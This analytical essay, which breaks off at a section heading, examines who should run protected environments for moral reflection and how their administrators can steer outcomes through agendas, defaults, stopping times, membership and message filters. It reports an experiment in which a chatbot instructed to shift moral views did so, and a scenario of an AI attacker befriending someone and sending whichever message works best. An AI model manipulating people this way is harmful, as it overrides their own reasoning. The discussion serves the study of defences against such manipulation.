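# Who should run protected environments for moral reflection, and how an administrator can steer them

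## What a protected environment for moral reflection is, and what its administrator does

A protected environment for moral reflection is a setting that limits outside influence, above all persuasion by AI systems, on people (the participants) who are thinking about what they value. Its administrator sets and applies the rules, and may be a person, a public body, a company or an AI system. The idea comes mostly from writers on advanced AI, who expect machines to argue, flatter and mislead more skilfully than people do, and who would like humanity to settle its largest moral questions with less of this influence. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found some experimental support for this worry in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Short conversations with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgments did shift them, and the change was still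 there two weeks later. But an administrator who decides what participants discuss and hear is also well placed to influence what they conclude.

### Deliberation without competition

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has set out the aim most fully. He separates deliberation from competition. Deliberation is thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking through disagreements and finding better ways to do all of this. Competition includes making money, racing to build infrastructure, running campaigns and advertisements, and fighting wars. He worries that competition changes the people who take part in it, because it pushes them to hand their affairs to whichever AI is ready first and to adopt whatever ideas spread best. After enough years, they may want things they would never have chosen in calmer conditions.

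People could in principle agree to pause competition until they have finished thinking. This would be hard because the pause would have to cover any economic development that might later give someone an edge. Christiano instead proposes letting competition continue but separating it from deliberation. For example, Alice and Bob each leave earning, bargaining and self-defence to AI systems that act faithfully on their behalf, while they slowly work out what they care about. Once they know, they tell their AIs how to use the influence the AIs have gained. If the arrangement works, Alice and Bob's conclusions depend very little on who was winning the competition.

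Christiano admits that persuasion does not fit the scheme, because it is part of both deliberation and competition. Alice cannot deliberate well alone, because Bob knows things she doesn't, they have conflicts to settle, and contact with other people helps keep her sane. But every conversation also gives Bob a chance to filter the facts or play on her fears. An AI that does what its owner intends doesn't solve this, since Bob may intend to manipulate Alice. Christiano suggests that they might think separately for a long time, or agree early to rule out certain kinds of manipulation, but he doubts that there is a clean answer.

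There is also no sharp test for telling honest argument from manipulation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks for patterns of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, uses working criteria. It counts a user's change of position after talking to an AI as genuine moral learning if the user reflected on the AI's perspective, integrated it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents their own values. That seems a reasonable rule for sorting transcripts, but it depends heavily on how the user feels about the change. A good manipulator would leave the feeling of authenticity intact, and participants in the experiment by Teng and colleagues rated the persuading chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. So an administrator who promises to let in honest argument and keep out manipulation will have to use judgment, and the environment's participants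 will have to trust it.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on philosophy and AI risk, asked Christiano how people could avoid hostile content without retreating into a bubble with trusted humans and AIs and blocking everything else. Christiano had no short answer, though he thought automated screening and legal liability for senders could solve much of the problem. The bubble Dai described is a nearly pure example of a protected environment.

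The most ambitious version is the long reflection, a proposed period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which humanity would work out what is ultimately of value. It would come before any irreversible step of immense importance, such as spreading to the stars.

Early accounts of the idea give little detail on who would be in charge. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects several, including two interviews with the philosopher William MacAskill. MacAskill wanted society to first bring extinction risks close to zero, then keep as many options open as possible. AI systems would do moral philosophy and supply arguments, while people would keep making the judgments about right and wrong, or hand them over to machines only gradually. He left the question of how to structure this for further work. He has kept the central commitment, and in an interview with Robert Wiblin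 recorded in February 2026 he still warned against locking in today's best guesses.

The proposed timescale has shortened. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay from July 2026, suggests that AI-assisted reflection might make more progress in a few years than unaided humans would in a thousand. That makes the proposal easier to take seriously as politics. It also gives the AI systems a bigger role, because in such a fast process they would choose most of the arguments people encounter, which is part of an administrator's job.

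### The administrator's tasks

The closest working model is the citizens' assembly, a group of residents, usually chosen by lot, who study a public question and make recommendations. Chwalisz, in *Good practice principles for deliberative processes for public decision making*, drew up eleven principles for such bodies from evidence that the OECD, the club of mostly rich democracies, had gathered on close to 300 cases. Many of them are in effect rules for an administrator, and they help to show what the job contains. In the order in which they arise, the tasks are these:

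1. Choosing the questions. The OECD asks for neutral phrasing in plain language. Neutral phrasing still leaves open which question the participants get and which answers are on the list.
2. Admitting people. Assemblies draw lots and then adjust the group to match the population by age, sex and so on, and sometimes by attitude.
3. Filtering messages. An assembly keeps lobbyists and activists away from its members. A shelter against AI persuasion would have to screen nearly everything that reaches a participant, including letters from friends, who may have had help writing them.
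4. Briefing. Somebody picks the documents and the experts. Under the OECD principles participants may call speakers of their own.
5. Moderating, which covers who speaks, for how long, and what the moderator treats as settled.
6. Ending the process. The OECD recommends at least four full days of meetings. Nobody knows the right figure for moral reflection, and if opinion drifts back and forth across the halfway line, whoever picks the closing day picks the answer.
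7. Reporting the result. The participants should have the final say over the wording of their recommendations, which is a sign of how much a summary can change.

These tasks give the administrator three kinds of power. Agenda control means choosing the questions, the options, their order, the default and when to decide. Access control means deciding which people and messages enter or leave. Framing control means choosing the information, wording, moderators and summaries used to present a question to participants.

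To stop the authority that commissioned an assembly from rigging it, the OECD mainly relies on putting an arm's-length team in charge, with the final say on process. This is sensible, but it transfers the power to that team without reducing it. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, the political theorist Samuel Bagg accepts much of the objection that bodies chosen by lot would only make elite manipulation worse. He argues that when randomly selected citizens get an open-ended task such as writing laws, substantial discretion passes to "elite agenda setters and facilitators". This suggests that the administrator of a moral reflection would also have substantial discretion, since few tasks are more open-ended than deciding what is worth valuing.

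### Measuring steering power

How much an administrator can do with these powers is a separate matter from whether it has them. Steering power is the chance of outcome X when the administrator wants X, minus the chance of X when the administrator wants the opposite, with the same participants in both cases:

steering power = P(X, if the administrator wants X) − P(X, if the administrator wants the opposite)

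In an invented example, sixty people spend a month considering whether their community should stop eating animals. If that month could be run a hundred times with the same people, 70 runs would end in yes when the administrator hoped for a yes, and 45 would end in yes when it hoped for a no. The administrator's steering power is the difference, 0.70 − 0.45, or 0.25. If it also chose the outside speakers and the closing date, the figures might become 90 and 20, which would raise its steering power to 0.70. Steering power would be zero if the administrator's wishes made no difference, whatever the sixty people concluded.

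Political science has an earlier version of this idea. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl defined one actor's power over another as a difference between two probabilities. If the Senate would raise taxes with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one, the appeal gives the president a power of 0.3. In Dahl's other example, a student has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays, but a 99% chance if his professor threatens to fail him, so the professor has a power of 0.98. Dahl's comparison between acting and not acting is hard to apply to an administrator, which cannot abstain because every reflection has a question, a briefing and an end. Comparing the results when the administrator has opposite wishes avoids this problem.

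It also doesn't require knowing the right answer. Some philosophers doubt that a person's considered values already exist, to be discovered, and think the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection was set up. If so, there may be no correct conclusion from which to measure a bias, but one can still ask whether the conclusion depends on what the administrator wants.

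A low steering power may reflect the group rather than the administrator. If the runs had come out at 99 and 97, the steering power of 0.02 might only mean that the sixty people had already made up their minds, and the same administrator could do far more with an undecided group. Comparing different cases is harder still. Dahl saw no valid way to combine the size of a change in probability with the number of people affected and the range of things they can be made to do. A steering power of 0.05 over a decision that binds every later generation is surely worse than 0.70 over what a village eats, but the measure alone does not show this.

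Dahl conceded that his own definition requires observations that may often be impossible. The same practical problem arises here, because nobody can run a month of reflection twice on the same people. The nearest substitute is to assign similar groups at random to different agendas, briefings or moderators, and compare the views they end up with.

### Steering on purpose, under orders and by accident

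Administrator capture happens when an administrator uses its role to steer the outcome, either for its own ends or for outsiders who control it. In the simplest case, the administrator has aims of its own. A ministry might want the participants to endorse its policy, an AI company might want them not to conclude that its products deserve rights, and an AI system might favour whatever values it happened to pick up in training.

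An administrator under outside control is harder to spot, since its own stated aims may be innocent. Dahl imagined a corporation whose president announces policies that everyone obeys at once. An investigator then finds that the head of sales had proposed every one of them beforehand. The person behind an administrator could be a funder, a government or an intruder who has altered an AI's instructions. Choosing members by lot offers little defence, because the staff who run the meetings are not chosen that way, and their smaller number makes them easier to capture. Lotteries do help protect the members. The OECD's *eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy overview* credits them with helping members to avoid being "captured" by interest groups, and it is hard to bribe sixty strangers whose names you learn at the last minute.

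An honest administrator can also steer people without meaning to, for example by installing an AI assistant that gives them a single recommendation to save time. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that giving citizens a single recommendation creates an anchoring effect, in which the first suggestion pulls later judgments towards it, and calls for several options instead.

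This is not strictly capture, because nobody is using the role to pursue an aim, and steering power measures only part of it. If the administrator's views influence its choice of experts, even unintentionally, the outcome will vary with those views and steering power will reflect that. But if the assistant offers the same draft answer whoever is in charge, that draft shifts the outcome while steering power stays at zero. Conflict-of-interest rules would also miss this effect. Detecting it requires comparing designs with and without the assistant, which is closer to Dahl's original measure.

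### Why insulation raises the stakes

Biased chairmen and slanted briefings are old problems, and open societies survive many of them, partly because other people interfere. The barrier around a protected environment blocks that interference along with outside manipulation. A critic outside cannot tell participants that an obvious option is missing. Participants who distrust a briefing have no other source to check it against, and there may be no witness if the administrator bends a rule.

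To illustrate the loss with made-up numbers, suppose that ten outsiders, working independently, each have a 20 per cent chance of spotting a missing option and telling the participants about it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If the administrator admits only one of them, the chance drops to 20 per cent. Real outsiders read the same newspapers and miss the same things, so the true drop would be smaller.

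The barrier can restrict what leaves the environment less than what enters it. Chwalisz wants agendas, briefing papers and recordings of the speakers published in good time, while small-group discussions stay private. Outsiders can then see much of what the administrator is doing, but they still can't reach the participants without its permission, so publication does more to expose steering afterwards than to correct it as it happens. That is usually soon enough for an assembly that advises a city council, because the council can reject the advice, but it may be too late for a reflection whose conclusion sets off something irreversible.

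Length makes this worse, because members of an assembly go home between meetings and talk to their families, while participants in a reflection that lasts for generations might have no life outside it. Christiano favours separating deliberation from competition, but is frightened that doing so would remove a crude check on sanity. Communities with badly broken habits of reasoning now tend to lose ground to others, and in a protected environment they might not. Dai fears that people will ask their AIs to guard them against drift in their values when they cannot tell drift from philosophical progress. An administrator that likes the participants' present beliefs has a strong incentive to call any change drift.

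No one has reported a protected environment for moral reflection in the age of AI that operates at scale. The evidence about what administrators can do therefore comes from juries, citizens' assemblies, experiments and theory, and it applies only imperfectly. Most assemblies deal with public policy, on which many members arrive without a firm opinion, and people are probably easier to move there than on convictions they have held since childhood. Evidence from assemblies would therefore overstate an administrator's power over moral reflection. But assembly members can also look things up in the evening, which would make the same evidence understate that power, and we don't know which effect is larger.

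## Choosing the questions, their order and the default

Agenda control can settle an outcome even when nobody lies, nobody withholds anything and every participant votes for what they think right. Three people are enough to show it. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lena must decide who gets first claim on their community's spare money: today's poor (A), future generations (B) or animals (C). After long thought, they rank the options like this:

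| Participant | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | C |
| Omar | B | C | A |
| Lena | C | A | B |

Ruth and Lena prefer A to B, Ruth and Omar prefer B to C, and Omar and Lena prefer C to A. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a circle, so the group has no favourite. Theorists call this a voting cycle.

The administrator now runs two votes, and the winner of the first faces the remaining option in the second. If B meets C first, B wins and then loses to A. If A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. If A meets C first, C wins and then loses to B. The option introduced last always wins, so an administrator who wants A to win only has to save it for the second vote. A wins with probability 1 if the administrator wants it to and 0 if the administrator doesn't, so the administrator's steering power is 1,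 the highest possible.

Omar might realise, when B is put against C, that if B wins, the money will go to A, his last choice. He therefore votes for C, which goes on to beat A. But an administrator who expects such foresight can put A against C first and keep B for the end. Lena now realises that if C wins, B, her last choice, will win the next vote, so she votes for A, and A wins after all. Foresight changes which order the administrator needs, but it doesn't protect the group from an administrator who knows how its members will vote.

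### From three options to any number

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, showed that majority cycles are close to the normal case once a question has more than one dimension, such as how much to give the poor and how much to give animals. The cycles then usually run through the whole space of options, and some sequence of votes leads from any starting point to any other. The theorem assumes that participants like an option less the further it lies from their ideal, and that they treat each vote as if it were the last. The administrator also has to know their preferences and be free to make as many proposals as it likes. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, dropped the assumption about distance and required only that preferences are continuous and that no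 two people's preferences coincide locally. Agendas can then reach virtually any point, including points that everyone likes less than some alternative.

That last possibility sounds absurd, but an example in Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, shows how it happens. Three voters rank four policies:

- voter 1: Z, W, X, Y
- voter 2: X, Y, Z, W
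- voter 3: Y, Z, W, X

The default is Z, and the agenda setter, who makes the proposals, wants W. All three voters prefer Z to W, so they would reject W in a direct vote. The setter instead proposes Y, which beats Z by two votes to one, then X, which beats Y, and finally W, which beats X. A majority supports each change, but the group ends up with an outcome that every member likes less than the default.

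Earlier theorists were reassured that voters' foresight could limit the setter. If the setter must announce the whole sequence in advance and the voters think ahead, the best outcome it can get here is X. Ali and colleagues dropped the announcement requirement and let the setter choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. With three rounds, the setter gets W again, even when voters foresee everything. If they reject Y in the first round, the remaining two rounds will lead to X. Two of the three voters prefer W to X, so those two vote for Y, knowing that it leads to W.

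Their general result is that a setter with enough rounds gets its favourite policy whatever the default, provided that for every other policy there is some alternative that both the setter and a majority prefer. In the standard spatial model, this condition almost always holds with three or more dimensions, so a setter facing a simple question can gain by bundling it with others, even ones already settled the way it wants. An administrator of moral reflection could usually find extra dimensions easily.

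There are limits to this. If every option lies on one scale and each participant likes options less the further they are from a single favourite, there is no cycle, and the median participant's favourite beats every other option. Even with several dimensions, Feld, Grofman and Miller found that steering votes towards the centre of opinion is much easier than steering them away from it, so plausible agendas will probably end near the centre. Reaching an extreme result would also take a long, strange series of proposals, which participants might well notice.

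Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, studied how agendas affect the decisions of real groups. Their work began in a large flying club to which they both belonged. The club had to choose the size and mix of its aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Preliminary talks had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members disagreed strongly about those. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, and the agenda they wrote led the club to choose the kind of fleet they wanted.

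Plott and Levine then moved to the laboratory, where they paid committee members according to which option the group chose, so that the experimenters knew everyone's ranking in advance. Each agenda was a series of questions that divided the remaining options into two sets. Different agendas led committees with the same preferences to different choices. Plott and Levine concluded that, within a range of circumstances whose limits they had not yet found, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. This is good evidence about people whose preferences stay fixed during the meeting, but weaker evidence about people who came to find out what they prefer.

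Participants may do little to punish an administrator who arranges the agenda to suit itself. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports a laboratory experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy in which chairs ordered the proposals in their own favour and the other members punished them only weakly. The chairs had reduced resentment by returning favours more often than ordinary members did.

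### Why a bad default helps the administrator

An administrator that controls the only proposal can also steer a group that has no cycle, if the participants dislike the default. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a setter, such as a school superintendent, who wants to spend more than the voters do. The setter makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and if the voters reject it, they get the default.

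Suppose participants are choosing what percentage of a common fund to reserve for future generations. The median participant wants m, the default is q, which is below m, and the setter's ideal is s, which is above m. If people mind a shortfall and an excess equally, the median participant will accept anything no further from m than q is. The highest such offer is m + (m − q), or 2m − q. The setter therefore gets

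result = the smaller of s and 2m − q

When m = 50 and the default q is 20, the median participant finds 80 no worse than 20, since both are 30 points from 50. A setter who wants 90 can therefore get 80, but could get only 55 if the default were 45. Although the participants' views are the same in both cases, the worse default moves the outcome 25 points closer to what the setter wants.

A setter with the opposite wish, who wanted as little as possible for future generations, would make no acceptable offer and leave the default in place, at 20 or at 45. So the result can vary by 60 points depending on what the setter wants when the default is 20, but by only 10 when it is 45. If the default is exactly 50, the setter's wishes can't change the result.

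Romer and Rosenthal showed, without assuming that shortfall and excess hurt equally, that lowering a default that is below the median never reduces approved spending and may raise it. Most voters may therefore be better off if the setter can levy some tax without their consent, because this removes the threat of having no service at all. They suggested Oregon's school budgets as a test because the default there was based on each district's spending around 1916, increased by 6 per cent a year, so no current official could control it.

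The default can be an expected outcome rather than a number. If participants believe that failing to agree will leave the question to whichever AI company acts first, they may accept almost any text the administrator proposes.

### Moral judgments without a vote

These results all concern voting, and one objection is that moral reflection is different. People who reflect together are supposed to exchange reasons and change their minds, and nobody expects a vote to reveal the moral truth about animals. Discussion might also help people agree on what their disagreement is about, which would put the options on a single scale and remove the cycle.

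I think this objection is strong against the theorems but much weaker against agenda control itself. A reflection that binds a community must eventually reach a conclusion, and unless everyone agrees, some rule must combine their views. The same cycle can also arise within one person. Someone torn between fairness, welfare and loyalty could rank A, B and C differently under each value, and settle on whichever option they considered last. There is also direct evidence that the order in which people consider moral cases affects their judgments, even when no voting is involved.

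Schwitzgebel and Cushman (*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, 2012) gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers and two comparison groups, changing only which dilemma came first. The order affected all three groups' judgments by a similar amount. It also seemed to influence which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. After one order, 62% of them accepted the doctrine of double effect, the view that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. After the other order, 46% did.

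These philosophers may have answered carelessly or had no settled view. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested this explanation on 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone read about a runaway boxcar that would kill five people. In the Switch case, someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person instead. In Push, someone shoves a hiker into its path, and in Drop, someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Each participant saw Switch and one of the other two, in random order, and rated the actions from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

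Switch got an average of 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, which moved it from slightly good to slightly bad. The order also changed how many people gave both cases in a pair the same rating:

| Pair of cases | Same rating, Switch first | Same rating, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

Philosophers were no less susceptible to order effects than other participants. Neither expertise on these particular problems nor a stable opinion beforehand reduced the effect. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share giving equal ratings went from 26% to 56%, a larger shift than among other philosophers, though the difference could be chance. Half of all participants were told to think of arguments on both sides and variants of the case, and were made to pause for 15 seconds. They took about twice as long to answer, but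 the order effects were just as large.

An effect of this size can matter more for a group than for its members. Suppose 61 people judge independently, at the rates in the table, whether Drop and Switch are morally equivalent, and the majority decides. The chance of a majority for equivalence is roughly 27% if they see Switch first and almost 100% if they see it second. The order shifts each person's probability by 0.24, but gives the administrator a steering power of about 0.73 over the group. Discussion could lower or raise this figure.

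The effect on principles has held up less well. In the larger experiment, philosophers endorsed double effect at about the same rate after either order (59% and 62%). The choice of cases did seem to matter for another principle. Of the philosophers who had read Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming them impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. An administrator who picks the examples may therefore have some influence on the general rules people draw from them, but the evidence is weak.

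Later work has generally supported the main finding about particular cases. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, report that other studies have confirmed the order effects, and that irrelevant extra options can also influence philosophers. Their own preregistered experiment included such a decoy option, but its effect on moral philosophers passed only a lenient statistical test. *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) extends the finding to law in five studies with 1,023 participants. Nearly all were laypeople, and they decided pairs of life-or-death cases, sometimes in groups. Order mattered there too, but typically for only one case in the pair, and sometimes the second judgment moved away from the first instead of towards it. An administrator who wanted to exploit this would probably need to test the cases on similar people first.

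Some philosophers reject the pessimistic reading. One case may teach people something relevant to the next, so a changed answer need not be a mistake. In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen defends the standard method of ethics on the ground that expertise with thought experiments depends on how one considers the scenarios. A pause of 15 seconds is a poor substitute for months of argument with colleagues, and participants in a long reflection could return to early cases and think again, but this would help only if they actually did it. Courts follow earlier rulings for the sake of predictability, which can preserve for decades a result that depended on the order in which cases arose. A reflection that treats each settled question as a foundation for the next would have the same weakness.

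### Stopping when the answer suits

Even with a fair question and a fair order, the administrator may be able to choose when to stop. Suppose a group starts evenly divided, and each week one person changes sides, with either direction equally likely. The administrator may end the process after any week, up to a limit of five. If it wants a yes, it stops as soon as yes is ahead, which happens at some point in 69% of cases. If it wants a no, it stops as soon as no is ahead, and yes then wins only 31% of the time. Its steering power is about 0.38, although it only watches the count and chooses when to stop. With a limit of 25 weeks, its steering power rises to 0.69, because the side it prefers has more time to get ahead. If the administrator could not choose the closing day, yes would win half the time, whichever answer it wanted.

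The power to decide when reflection ends is unusually easy to disguise. An administrator who likes the current answer can say that the participants have reached a considered view, and one who dislikes it can say that they need more time. Either statement could be sincere, since nobody has a reliable test for when moral reflection is complete. Reopening a question can be disguised in much the same way, and an administrator who can ask again after every refusal needs to win only once. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) extends its analysis to a similar case, in which an agenda setter exploits a sequence of elections.

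### Four checks on agenda control

**Letting participants add questions and options** is the oldest democratic answer. *Agenda Democracy* (Carpenter, 2023) takes from Robert Dahl the requirement that the people alone should decide what goes on the agenda, and from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider the claim that defining the alternatives is "the supreme instrument of power". The right to add options works well in the common fund example. Somebody proposes 50, it beats the administrator's 80, and the bad default no longer affects the result.

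A right to add options works less well where there is a cycle, because a new option can always beat the current one, which gives the advantage to whoever is allowed to speak last. Participants can also misuse the right. Carpenter recalls the New York senator Chauncey Depew, who slowed a popular amendment for the direct election of senators by attaching federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would never accept. And people can only add options they think of. Campaigners against slavery had to petition legislatures to take up a subject that many members assumed they could not or should not touch. A protected environment that turned away such petitions would lose this source of new questions. The right is also of little use if participants cannot change the remit, as may happen when a government sets it for a citizens' assembly.

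In the case of Ruth, Omar and Lena, drawing the order by lot gives each option a one-in-three chance of coming last, so the administrator's steering power falls from 1 to zero. The result is still arbitrary, but nobody has chosen it. The lottery removes steering power only if the list of options is fixed first. Working through the possible orders shows that if the administrator may add one near-copy of an existing option, a copy of A raises C's chance of winning from 4 in 12 to 5 in 12, while a copy of B lowers it to 3 in 12. The gap between those two chances gives the administrator a steering power of about 0.17 over C.

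It would be better to show participants the moral cases in different random orders. This cancels some of the bias, and comparing the answers shows how much the order affects them. Participants would then know which of their conclusions to revisit.

**A harmless default.** In the single-offer model, a default close to the median view leaves the administrator little to threaten people with. But the median is what the reflection is meant to discover, so nobody can confidently set the default there. If the default is too high, an administrator who wants a high figure can leave it in place. The most attractive default for moral questions is to do nothing irreversible until people agree, but this can still harm some. If a community keeps eating animals while it considers whether to stop, the delay does the animals great harm and suits an administrator who wants the practice to continue. A good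 default also doesn't protect against an administrator who can make many proposals, because the result of Ali and colleagues holds for any starting point.

**Fixing the end date beforehand** removes the administrator's power to stop at a convenient moment, as long as someone sets the date before anyone knows which way opinion is leaning. But Ali and colleagues found that a known deadline allows an agenda setter to get its way with farsighted voters, while in related models where the group can reconsider forever, the setter is severely constrained. The setter does better with a moderate number of rounds than with one round or no limit. So a fixed date could make things worse if the administrator keeps the sole right to make proposals until then. It is much safer if participants can add options up to an earlier cut-off, the final decision is a single vote on the whole list, and the participants,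 but not the administrator, can reopen the question later.

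## Deciding who and what gets in

An administrator can influence a conclusion before anyone speaks, by deciding who takes part. Suppose the public is evenly split on whether to stop eating animals, and the administrator interviews volunteers to check that they are suited to long reflection. The interviews are slightly harder on supporters, so only 80 of them get in for every 100 opponents, and they make up about 44% of the pool. If a lottery draws 101 members from this pool and they vote according to their existing views, the chance of a majority for the supporters falls from 50% to about 13%. An administrator who could tilt the interviews either way would have a steering power of about 0.74.

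Adding members makes the problem worse. The supporters would win 35% of the time in a group of 11, but only about once in 5,000 draws in a group of 1,001. The smaller side can win only by luck in the draw, and that luck is less likely in a large group.

An administrator can tilt the membership without meaning to. Ireland's national assembly of 2016–18 excluded anyone who had campaigned, or intended to campaign, for an interest group on its topics, according to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*. People who had only expressed an opinion could still join. The rule was reasonable, since interest groups could make submissions instead. But on a question like eating animals, one side probably has far more campaigners than the other, so the same rule would exclude more people from that side.

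### What a lottery prevents

Selection by lot stops the administrator from choosing individual participants. If the lottery covered every resident and everyone it picked turned up, the administrator would have no influence over membership. In practice, organisers send out thousands of invitations and most people decline. A second lottery then picks the members from those who accept, within quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education.

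Refusals can skew the pool as much as a biased interviewer can. If 5% of opponents accept the invitation but only 4% of supporters do, supporters again make up 44% of the pool, and a fair draw of 101 people again gives them a 13% chance of a majority. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) describes the pools as usually highly self-selected, in ideology as well as demographics.

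Quotas can correct this for the traits the organisers measure. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, give the example of a 100-person panel for Wisconsin, which might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters. Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, present a method that estimates how likely each volunteer was to accept, then gives the kinds of people who rarely accept better odds in the second lottery. This gives everyone in the population a nearly equal chance of serving, while still meeting the quotas.

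Neither method corrects a skew that nobody has measured. A panel could match the census on age, sex and schooling and still contain too few people who care about animals. Someone also has to choose the categories, and it isn't obvious which ones matter for moral reflection. A quota for moral outlook would help, but the administrator would have to sort people by their starting views, and volunteers might lie about theirs to improve their chances of being selected.

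### Dropouts, replacements and expulsions

Some groups are more likely than others to drop out after the draw. In 25 American and Canadian assemblies studied by Assos and colleagues, dropout rates were disproportionately high among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education. Likely reasons include illness, a lost babysitter and a last-minute shift at work, which are harder to cope with on little money. An administrator can therefore alter the membership without rejecting anyone, by choosing awkward dates or declining to pay for childcare.

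Organisers usually keep alternates ready, and they must choose them before they know who will drop out. Assos and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses past dropout rates to pick the alternates most likely to restore the quotas. An administrator that commits to such a procedure in advance loses most of its discretion over replacements.

The Irish assembly shows how much discretion an administrator can have over membership. It had 99 seats for citizens and replaced 53 members, 20 of whom had never attended a meeting. While it was considering the constitutional ban on abortion, the chair decided to stop replacing people who left, because newcomers would have missed too much of the material. That was sensible, but it also affected who would vote.

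A more serious problem emerged in early 2018. The company that recruited members was supposed to find them only by knocking on doors, but one recruiter phoned seven people found through friends and family. All seven attended a weekend on how Ireland runs referendums, and voted, before a random check by the staff uncovered the breach. The Citizens' Assembly removed the seven and announced that it could no longer determine the majority view on four questions, two of which had been decided by majorities of 52% and 51%.

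The assembly attributed this to one recruiter's conduct, but an administrator could plant seven members deliberately. If those seven always voted with the administrator and the other 92 members were each equally likely to vote either way, the administrator would have a 77% chance of winning. Its steering power would be about 0.53.

Expulsion is more dangerous still where a decision must be unanimous, because removing one person can change the outcome. In an American criminal case that FindLaw reproduces, a jury announced a unanimous verdict against a defendant named Matthews, but when the court polled the jurors, they were split 11 to 1. The trial judge dismissed the lone holdout, and the appeal court reversed the convictions. Under the rule it applied, a dismissal cannot stand if the record shows any reasonable possibility that it stemmed from the juror's view of the case.

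In *United States v. Litwin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit applied the same rule to a juror who had been a criminal defence lawyer. The trial judge removed her after other jurors complained, partly because she had allegedly refused to deliberate. The appeal judges were convinced that her doubts about the prosecution might have been the real reason. Markovitz (2001) reports that three federal appeal courts had adopted versions of this rule by 2001, and that where it applies, the judge may not dismiss the juror or investigate further.

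The rule can protect a juror who really is refusing to deliberate, but it would still suit moral reflection well. An administrator who wants to remove a dissenter will probably say that she isn't reflecting properly. Outsiders will rarely be able to tell whether the administrator objects to her method or to her conclusion, and the rule would let her stay when there is such doubt.

### A filter that decides which ideas can spread

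Access control also covers messages. Christiano expects automated screening to read most of his messages before he does and tell him what effect each is meant to have. Dai asked how this would work against an attacker who tells an AI to befriend Christiano, perhaps over many years, and maximize the chance that he adopts some moral theory and spreads it. Each message would look like ordinary conversation about right and wrong.

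Dai tried to design the filter himself. Christiano's AI could keep a model of what an uncompromised Dai might say, and flag anything at or beyond the edge of that range. But Dai's views would change naturally over time, so the model would have to predict those changes too. If he changed his mind in a way the model had not predicted, his own AI might warn him that mentioning it would make Christiano's AI more likely to block him, and he might then keep quiet. Moral progress would come to depend more on what the filters predict than on what people think.

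The filter could also prevent people from fixing it. To improve the model, they would have to discuss its faults with one another. If they can't tell a sincere proposal for a better model from an attempt to corrupt the current one, they can't safely accept any proposal, and the early mistakes become permanent.

Christiano replied that he would judge messages by their effects rather than try to work out whether the speaker had been compromised. He thinks recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. The clearest case is an attacker who generates many messages and sends the one it predicts will work best. A defender with equal skill would make the same prediction and could warn the recipient or block the message.

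He supported this with a simple model. Let X be the judgment Christiano would reach after ideal deliberation, and X′ the judgment he reaches in practice. His AI sees X′ and acts on its best guess about X. An attacker sends a message to distort X′. If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, it expects the distortion and allows for it, so the attacker cannot predictably shift the AI's guess. For example, if a message will raise Christiano's confidence in a view from 50% to 70% whether or not the view is right, an AI that knows this will treat his 70% as it would have treated 50%.

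This protects the AI's actions but not Christiano's beliefs. A protected environment exists to protect its participants' beliefs, so the AI would also have to warn them in time.

Christiano also conceded that nobody has a definition of ideal deliberation, and that an AI deferring to a person differs from an AI treating that person's judgment as evidence. He conceded too that other people's behaviour is evidence about X, and that attackers may know things about those people that the defender does not. He thinks the argument survives, but becomes fuzzier, if no one can tell deliberation from manipulation.

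The hardest case is an attacker who sends only things that a sincere person might have said. Suppose half of a sincere friend's remarks would nudge Christiano towards some conclusion. An attacker who drafts four natural remarks each time and sends the most effective will have a nudge to send 94% of the time. A sincere friend would produce nine or more nudges in ten remarks only about 1% of the time, so a capable filter would soon flag the pattern. But if the best arguments favour that conclusion, a sincere friend might also produce nine nudges in ten. The filter can't distinguish the two because it doesn't have access to the drafts the attacker threw away.

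Christiano thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on things other people know and you and your AI do not, or when you have chosen to defer to a process that involves other people. Both conditions are normal in collective moral reflection. He also expected people to put off most moral deliberation until the dangerous period was over. He thought the overall problem might be too hard for civilisation to cope with, although not especially hard in principle.

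### When the defender is also the manipulator

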